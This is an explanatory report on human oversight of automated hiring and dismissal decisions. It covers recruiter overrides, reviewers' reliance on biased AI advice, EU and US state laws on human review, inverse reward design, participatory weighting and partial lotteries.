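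The researchers counted an exception each time a recruiter hired one applicant over another with a better colour, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A recruiter who hires one of each has chosen one yellow applicant over four greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, so her exception rate is 40%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

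Recruiters who made more exceptions to the hiring test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Among recruiters at the same site with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) was associated with 6% shorter stays, or about six days for a typical worker. The test also helped less at sites that often ignored it. Where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average, the test increased tenure by about 9% instead of 25%.

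Discretion was not assigned at random, and the data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions must have been yellow applicants hired after greens turned the job down. The most direct check on individual overrides compares applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month but who started work in a later one with the people hired ahead of them. Greens who were passed over stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate was imprecise. Choosing a red applicant over a green or yellow one therefore looks like a mistake on average, while choosing a yellow over a green may have made little difference.

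These recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

### Formulas and experts with the same information

The recruiters could have gone wrong in gathering information or in combining it. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) examines how information is combined. It pools 17 studies that used the same kinds of data about people, such as test scores and interview marks, to make predictions in two ways. In *mechanical* combination, a formula treats everyone's data alike. In *holistic* combination, an expert or a panel judges the data as a whole. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and later outcomes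 at work.

| Outcome | Mechanical | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |

Assuming normal distributions, an employer that hires the top 20% of applicants would gain 0.62 standard deviations of job performance if its predictions correlate 0.44 with performance, and 0.39 if they correlate 0.28. The formula predicted job performance better than the experts did in all nine samples that measured it, although the difference in correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 and the largest came from only 35 people. Some of the advantage is an artefact, because weights fitted to one group predict less well for the next. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, and under their strictest correction the advantage disappeared for two of the five work and academic outcomes they studied.

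The experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and often had more information than the formula used. Their main weakness seems to have been inconsistency. An expert may stress past achievements for one candidate and an interview for another, and these adjustments usually make the prediction worse. Earlier researchers had fitted formulas to experts' own past judgements and found that the formulas predicted better than the experts did. What the experts added to a formula typically had little or no predictive value.

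In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judgment on average. But formulas did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

These findings do not refute Binns's argument. A fact that matters for only one applicant in 500 barely changes a correlation, though it may decide the outcome for her. The experts were also predicting how everyone would do, which is a different task from hearing a rejected applicant explain what her score omitted.

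### What the recruiters may have wanted instead

The recruiters may have been pursuing something the researchers did not measure, which is the problem of omitted payoffs again. The test's vendor advertised it as a way to reduce turnover, so judging recruiters by their hires' tenure holds them to the outcome the test was good at predicting.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether recruiters were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers. They used data on output per hour, such as the number of calls a person handled, for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. If recruiters were making this trade, those who made more exceptions should have hired people with higher output. Instead, a one standard deviation higher exception rate was associated with output 2.3% of a standard deviation lower, with a margin of error from 6.4% lower to 1.7% higher. This practically rules out a worthwhile gain in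 speed.

Tenure and output per hour don't cover everything a recruiter might be aiming for. Output per hour omits whether the caller's problem was solved, and neither measure reflects the value of offering a chance to someone returning from years of caring for a relative. But a recruiter who simply preferred people like herself would leave the same record, so an employer that cares about such aims cannot tell from these measures which kind of recruiter it has.

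Kuncel and colleagues answer the objection by using several outcomes. Supervisors' ratings cover more of a job than tenure does, but they contain the supervisors' biases. Among the three work outcomes, the experts came closest to the formula's accuracy when predicting advancement, perhaps because they noticed qualities that help people get promoted, whether or not those qualities improve their work. No outcome in the review measures whether applicants were treated fairly.

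The case against unrestricted discretion is fairly strong where the employer wants longer tenure or higher performance ratings. It is weaker where reviewers may depart from the score only for a stated fact that the score omits. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest intermediate policies, such as capping the number of exceptions or giving recruiters more feedback about how their hires turned out.

### Reviewers who follow biased advice

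Reviewers can also fail by overriding too few automated recommendations. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a racially biased recommendation. Their 528 participants were US adults from an online research panel, not professional recruiters, and the AI's advice was simulated.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. Participants had no AI advice in the first round. In the other three, they received neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice,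 in random order. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer.

| AI advice | Advice favouring White candidates | Chance that participants chose two White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% (balanced) | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
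| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices matched the bias in moderately biased advice almost exactly, and they resisted severe bias only slightly. Distrusting the advice gave little protection, since even among participants who called it poor, severe bias in favour of the other group cut the chance of choosing two White candidates by about 45 percentage points. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference in an exploratory analysis. When participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before the task, their choices shifted against stereotype by about 13 points, but no single comparison was statistically reliable.

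The researchers' Brookings article, *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, concludes that people cannot adequately spot and correct AI bias in their own decisions. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. Because the four qualified candidates were equally good, following the advice did not lower the quality of the choice, and a participant with no preference could sensibly use it to break a tie. Participants received a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for reading carefully. In 15% of rounds they picked the unqualified candidate, and Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds as failures of attention. They also discarded another 429 rounds because of an error in the advice.

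However, real screening involves many near-ties and little time, so the conditions are plausible. Professionals may not do much better. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research in which even experienced recruiters who said they were sceptical of AI sometimes accepted its feedback when its recommendations were inconsistent.

An employer cannot tell from the number of overrides whether its reviewers are correcting the software's errors. Suppose software rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer reverses 100 rejections. A reviewer who finds every error corrects all 100, while one who reverses rejections at random corrects about 10 and lets through about 90 unsuitable people. Both have an override rate of 10%. The employer would have to check whether the overrides were right and recheck a sample of the rejections the reviewer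 upheld.

The order of work may also matter. In the experiment, participants without AI advice chose evenly for high-status jobs. A reviewer who reads the application and writes down her own view before seeing the score can at least compare the two. Wilson and colleagues did not test this procedure, which would remove much of the time saving that leads employers to buy the software.

### Europe and the word "solely"

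European data-protection law gives people a right not to face significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* quotes it. The word "solely" gives employers an obvious way to avoid this rule by having someone approve whatever the software recommends.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's decisions to shut drivers out of its app as solely automated, even though Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. Uber's systems had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud, and the court found that the staff's part was little more than symbolic. Under this approach, review is meaningful only if the reviewer examines the case and could change the result. In a related case, the court ordered Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, to give drivers information about its automated scoring.

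The EU's AI Act classes systems for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and employers must assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. The duties address the weakness that Wilson and colleagues found, but a reviewer who knows about over-reliance may still have only a minute for each résumé.

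### California's law on discipline and dismissal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), from 1 July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for the decision.

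National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent when her file shows she was on protected leave. The employer could not use that output to dismiss her. The words "incomplete" and "misleading" matter here because the timecards were accurate but left out her leave. But the law also lets a reviewer corroborate a decision using the system's own data. If a reviewer checked Leila's low output per calendar month against the same task counts, the figures would agree. The reviewer would have to open the leave records to discover the problem.

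The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers have to judge whether a decision meets that test, much as they judge whether a tool "substantially" assists a decision under New York City's Local Law 144. An employer that says people made the choice, as Meta does in the lawsuit over its layoffs, could still face a dispute about how much those people relied on scores. Employers must give employees written notice after a decision that relied primarily on a system, and employees can ask for a description of the data the system used about them. The state labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

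This law gives job applicants no right to review. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) describes a broader bill that would also have covered hiring and promotion, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even innocuous tools. He also objected that its limits on using customer ratings as the main data for such decisions could stop employers from using automated tools to reward high performers.

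### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's new AI law covers job applicants. It was signed in May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, and replaces a broader 2024 act that was repealed before it took effect. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026) explains that the law applies when a tool's output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A decision therefore doesn't have to be "solely" automated to be covered. The law would probably cover a recruiter who reads only the top 50 of 400 ranked applications.

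After an adverse decision, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can then ask for human review, which the employer must offer to the extent commercially reasonable. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, and must not defer to the system's output. Applicants can correct inaccurate personal data, such as a wrong leaving date, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the date is accurate but the applicant had a good reason for leaving, they have to persuade the reviewer.

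Review on request serves individual justice better than a routine check of every file, because the applicant can supply facts missing from the file. But it helps only those who ask, and people who have found another job or expect to lose may not ask.

The details were still unsettled in late October 2026. Draft rules published on 6 October would clarify what makes a review meaningful, and the comment period closed on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and any duty to comply. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's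 *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). A federal court order agreed to by both sides bars him from starting enforcement for a set period, so employers may have to offer reviews from January, before anyone can penalise them for refusing.

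## Methods for stating objectives better

When a reviewer corrects one mistaken rejection, the rule that caused it still applies to the next applicant. If the same mistake keeps happening, the employer needs a better specification. Researchers have proposed several ways to write one, but they have tried some of them only on simulated robots, food donations or research grants.

### Reading a scorecard as evidence

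People who write a scorecard have certain applicants in mind, and the weights they choose may make sense only for those applicants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine treat its written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in familiar situations, and allow that this evidence may be a poor guide to unfamiliar ones.

In their example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, thinking only of dirt and grass. The robot later comes to lava, which her formula does not mention, and may drive straight in if it follows the formula literally. A formula that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on every map without lava, so leaving lava out of her formula is not evidence that she doesn't mind the robot driving into it.

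The method starts with a list of objectives the author might have had and a probability for each. It then updates the probabilities:

P(w | written objective) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(w)) / Z(w)

Here *w* is a possible true objective, and V(w) is how good the written objective's results in familiar situations would be if *w* were right. A higher β means more trust in the author's skill. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × V) over everything the author could have written instead, which stops an objective from seeming more likely just because it gives all results high scores. The machine then takes the action with the best worst-case score across the objectives that remain plausible.

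The same steps work for a scorecard. Suppose a retailer gives 2 points for each year in retail and adds a test mark out of 10. The manager who wrote the scorecard was thinking of a choice between Maya and Owen, who had both served the public only in shops. The manager may really have cared about retail experience, about any experience with the public, or about the test alone. Priya and Nadia apply later, and Nadia has spent ten years on a hospital reception desk.

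| Applicant | Years in retail | Years serving the public | Test mark | Score if retail counts | Score if any public work counts | Score if only the test counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Owen | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Priya | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Nadia | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The written scorecard picks Maya over Owen, which is right under the first two objectives and wrong under the third. If all three start out equally likely, the manager could have written any of them, and β is 1, the formula gives 48% to each of the first two and 4% to the third. The formula cannot distinguish between the first two because they give the same results for everyone the manager had in mind, even though their results for Nadia are completely different.

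Taken literally, the cautious rule selects Priya over Nadia, because it compares each applicant's lowest score, which is 6 for Priya and 5 for Nadia. An employer who averaged the three objectives would choose Nadia, who scores 14.6 to Priya's 13.6. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions other cautious rules, such as comparing each option with a familiar baseline. If the baseline is Maya, that rule also favours Priya.

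Caution therefore works against the career-changer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. A robot usually loses little by going around something unfamiliar, but a shop that turns Nadia away may be repeating the original scorecard's mistake. By contrast, the exploration bonus in Li and colleagues' hiring model counts uncertainty in an applicant's favour.

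For hiring, detecting disagreement is probably the more useful part of the method. Software could flag Nadia's application and ask the manager whether experience outside shops counts, and one answer would settle every later case of the same kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

Their evidence comes from simulated robots on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the formula literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector. All the robots did worse when software first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass or target, because the software could label lava as the target. A résumé parser that forces every career into a few standard categories could cause the same problem.

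Nobody appears to have tested the method in hiring. It also works only if the list includes the true objective or something close to it. If the retailer's form asks only for years in retail, no objective on the list can give Nadia credit for her ten years. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) offers a more practical idea from robotics. Designers write a separate objective for each environment, and software infers what the objectives have in common. A manager might likewise find it easier to score a few career-changers and a few returning parents separately than to write one scorecard for everyone.

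### Job analysis and local validation

Somebody has to realise that work outside shops is relevant before a form can include a question about it. Personnel psychologists look for such omissions through *job analysis*, a systematic study of what a job involves. An analyst watches people at work, interviews them and their supervisors, and lists the tasks. Employees then rate how often each task comes up and how much a mistake would matter. For the important tasks, the analyst works out which skills a new employee needs on the first day and which training can supply.

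At the retailer, job analysis might show that staff calm an angry customer every day, and that a week's training is enough to learn the till. The retailer would then add patience to the scorecard and might remove years of retail experience. Job analysis therefore addresses both omitted values and outdated requirements, such as those that employers in *Hidden Workers* carried over from old advertisements. Its findings are limited because employees may exaggerate the difficulty of their work, and they describe the job as people do it now.

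The evidence for it in employment is mostly indirect. Structured interviews usually take their questions from a job analysis, but they may succeed more because they are consistent.

*Local validation* checks whether a score predicts performance in the employer's own jobs. The quick way is to test current employees and compare their scores with their performance. A better but slower way is to test applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and compare scores with performance a year later. Either method can show that a test that worked elsewhere doesn't work for this employer.

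Small employers will struggle to tell whether an interview score predicts performance. Among people hired from the top 20% of scorers, the correlation between the two may be only 0.21. If a shop studies 100 such hires, chance alone could put its estimate anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.39. With 30 hires, the range is about −0.16 to 0.53, and the shop might well conclude that a useful score is worthless. It would do better to pool its results with those of similar shops.

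A large sample doesn't help if the performance measure is wrong, or if decisions based on the score change the outcome, which Guerdan and colleagues point out can happen. If managers give high scorers the best shifts and the most training, those employees will do better, and the score will look valid even if it was assigned at random.

### Letting affected people set the weights

Job analysis can show that patience and product knowledge both matter, but not how many unsuitable people an employer should interview to avoid missing one good applicant. That depends on whose time and whose chances matter more. Often nobody decides such trade-offs deliberately, and a language model that grades applications applies implicit weights from its training. In *participatory weighting*, the people a system affects set these trade-offs.

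In the best-known example, *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Each donation involves a choice between a nearby recipient, which saves volunteers driving time, and one whose clients are in greater need. The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors.

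Each participant chose between two recipients 40 to 50 times. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and other factors, and software worked out the weights that best explained the choices. Many participants also wrote a scorecard by hand. They then saw where the scorecard and the learned weights gave different results, and picked the one that better matched their beliefs. Ten of the 15 who made this comparison picked the learned weights.

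For every donation, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients. The *Borda rule* combines the rankings by giving an option one point for every option ranked below it. Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%, and even donors gave their own group the lowest or joint-lowest share.

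Lee and colleagues ran the combined system on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received least would have got about 20% of donations, up from about 5% under the charity's dispatchers, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. This is encouraging, but the dispatchers were easy to beat because they often chose whatever was convenient. The study did not compare the system with a scorecard written by the staff alone, so the improvement may come more from using consistent weights than from who chose them.

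The weights also depended on the method of asking. When one staff member chose between pairs of options, her choices gave the most weight to travel time, but the scorecard she wrote by hand favoured poorer areas. She thought her choices were more realistic and the scorecard more idealistic. An employer could likewise get different weights from the same manager depending on which method it used.

There are far fewer studies in employment. *Navigating Multi-Stakeholder Incentives and Preferences* (2023) involved people in designing alternatives for gig workers, but it addressed well-being and regulation, not the weights in a hiring or promotion score. Employers who try participatory weighting also risk what *The Right to AI* (2025) calls "participation fatigue", in which people lose interest after repeated consultations without tangible results.

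### Whose weights should count

Food donors and food pantries want broadly similar things, but employers, applicants and colleagues often do not. Suppose three candidates want to become team leader, and each group ranks them using its own weights for the criteria.

| | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Ada | Bea | Cal |
| Colleagues | Bea | Cal | Ada |
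| Past applicants | Cal | Bea | Ada |

With equal votes, Bea wins with 4 points, against 3 for Cal and 2 for Ada. The employer's favourite wins only if the employer has more than 60% of the votes, assuming colleagues and applicants split the rest equally. Somebody therefore has to set the voting shares before the vote, and that choice can matter as much as the weights inside each ranking.

Employers have a good claim to the largest say in setting the weights, since they pay for a bad appointment and answer for it in court. Colleagues know the work and have to live with the result, though they may prefer people like themselves. Applicants usually each have the most to lose, but each has a reason to favour weights that suit their own record, and the people a filter excludes are hard to find. WeBuildAI had a similar gap, since the people who ate the food took no part and staff at the recipient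 organisations spoke for them.

A vote can also hide a conflict. Manheim warns that when people want incompatible things, a compromise measure may be incoherent, and that using it is often worse than doing nothing. He recommends first holding a structured discussion to seek a result everyone can accept.

It may be more sensible to choose which questions to put to a vote than to decide how to divide the votes. Which skills predict good work is a factual question that job analysis and validation can answer better than a vote. Affected people can contribute more on questions the data cannot settle, such as whether a year spent caring for a parent should count against an applicant. The law limits both kinds of decision. For example, colleagues cannot exclude older applicants by majority vote.

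### Lotteries among near-equal candidates

Scores will be imprecise even if everyone accepts the weights used to calculate them. Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 10 points, and 80% of the variation reflects real differences between people while the rest is chance. If one applicant scores 72 and another 70, the chance that the first is really better is only about 61%, yet a cut-off at 71 treats the difference as certain. For a gap of 10 points, the chance is about 92%.

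In a *partial lottery*, the employer accepts the clearly strongest candidates, rejects the clearly weakest and draws lots among the rest. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) describes how to find near-equals by putting a margin of error around each score and leaving candidates unranked if their ranges overlap. The margins can be wider for groups that a model scores less accurately. But overlaps do not sort people into neat bands. With a margin of 4 points, 80 overlaps with 74 and 74 with 68, but 80 is clearly above 68.

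Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base a moral argument for lotteries on the work of the philosopher John Broome. Broome held that people can have a *claim* to something, meaning that fairness requires others to give it to them. An applicant's merit can give her a claim to a job once there is a vacancy. If two people have equal claims and only one can win, fairness requires giving each an equal chance. Broome thought it implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should have no chance at all. He proposed a lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims, so that even the losers have had a chance.

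The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can itself be very unfair. In medicine, it could give a scarce treatment to a patient with a 1% chance of survival over one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues accept the point and limit the lottery to candidates near the cut-off.

A defender of merit can still object to that version. A 61% chance of picking the better applicant beats a coin toss, and the higher scorer may have worked for those two points. In the example, an employer who tosses a coin loses an average of 0.8 points of real ability, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. That loss is small, but a private employer may deny owing anyone a chance at all. Jain and colleagues reply that the loss may be illusory when the model's target and data are doubtful. Many hiring scores do have doubtful targets and data, but that is also a reason to improve the target.

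Their stronger argument concerns applicants whom every employer rejects. In their simulations with at least three decision-makers, the share of people whom everyone rejected fell by more than 20% when the decision-makers gave up about 2% of the expected benefit. Large employers that all screen with the same vendor's model have much more reason to consider this than a shop with one vacancy, which would gain little and would probably learn more by asking its two finalists another question.

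The paper's real data come from unemployment records, not hiring. Using Swiss records from 2003, Jain and colleagues predicted who would still be out of work after a year, and simulated giving a quarter of them places on support programmes. Filling half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off reduced the share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed by only 0.8%. They also retrained the model 11 times on random halves of the training data, and drew lots only among people whom some versions selected and others did not. With one type of model, 32% of the places were filled by lottery, and the success rate fell from 64.3% to 64.1%.

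Several research funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation, use partial lotteries, in part because reviewers then spend less time arguing over near-ties. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found that the usual design is flawed because its boundaries are as sharp as the cut-off it replaces. In data from two AI conferences and the Swiss foundation, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

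Their alternative makes an applicant's chance of getting through rise linearly with the score. If applicants below 60 have no chance and those above 80 are certain to get through, each point in between adds five percentage points. One generous marker can then no longer raise an applicant's chance from zero to a good one.

Whether or not lotteries are fair, they help employers test their scoring. An employer that chooses at random among applicants near the cut-off hires some it would otherwise have rejected, so it can compare later performance across a wider range of scores. This reduces the selective labels problem and provides some of the data that local validation lacks.

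### Designing measures that hold up

Applicants and employees will adapt to a better specification too. Manheim describes ways to design measures that account for this, and supports them with arguments and examples but no trial.

He recommends using several measures. For example, if a school's rating is half reading and half arithmetic, adding even a rough measure of science would reduce the pressure to drop science. But more measures do not help if people can game them all in the same way. If a call centre already counts calls, also counting messages adds little protection, because staff can rush both.

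An employer can also set a standard to reach instead of a quantity to maximise. Sales staff who get a bonus for meeting a target have less reason to steal credit or pressure customers than staff who compete for first place. But a limit can turn into a target, as when airlines began scheduling crews close to the legal maximum of duty hours. The medical-device company's lowered AI-query quota is the closest thing to a workplace test of this advice, and many employees there stopped once they reached the new number.

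Before introducing a measure, managers can hold a *pre-mortem*, imagining that it has failed and working out how. The people who will work under the measure are probably the best people to ask. Manheim also recommends fixed dates for reviewing each measure, because behaviour changes even when the formula does not. At a review, the employer can drop a measure, change its weight, or stop rewarding it and use it only to see who needs help.

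Those reviews need evidence from outside the score. Overzealous selling, for example, tends to lead later to fewer repeat sales or less satisfied customers. A retailer that rewards monthly sales could check every quarter how many customers come back, and leave that figure out of everyone's rating. If sales rise while the number of returning customers falls, the score is probably rewarding the wrong thing. The check works only while nobody's pay or promotion depends on that figure, so a retailer that adds it to the score will have to track a different outcome.
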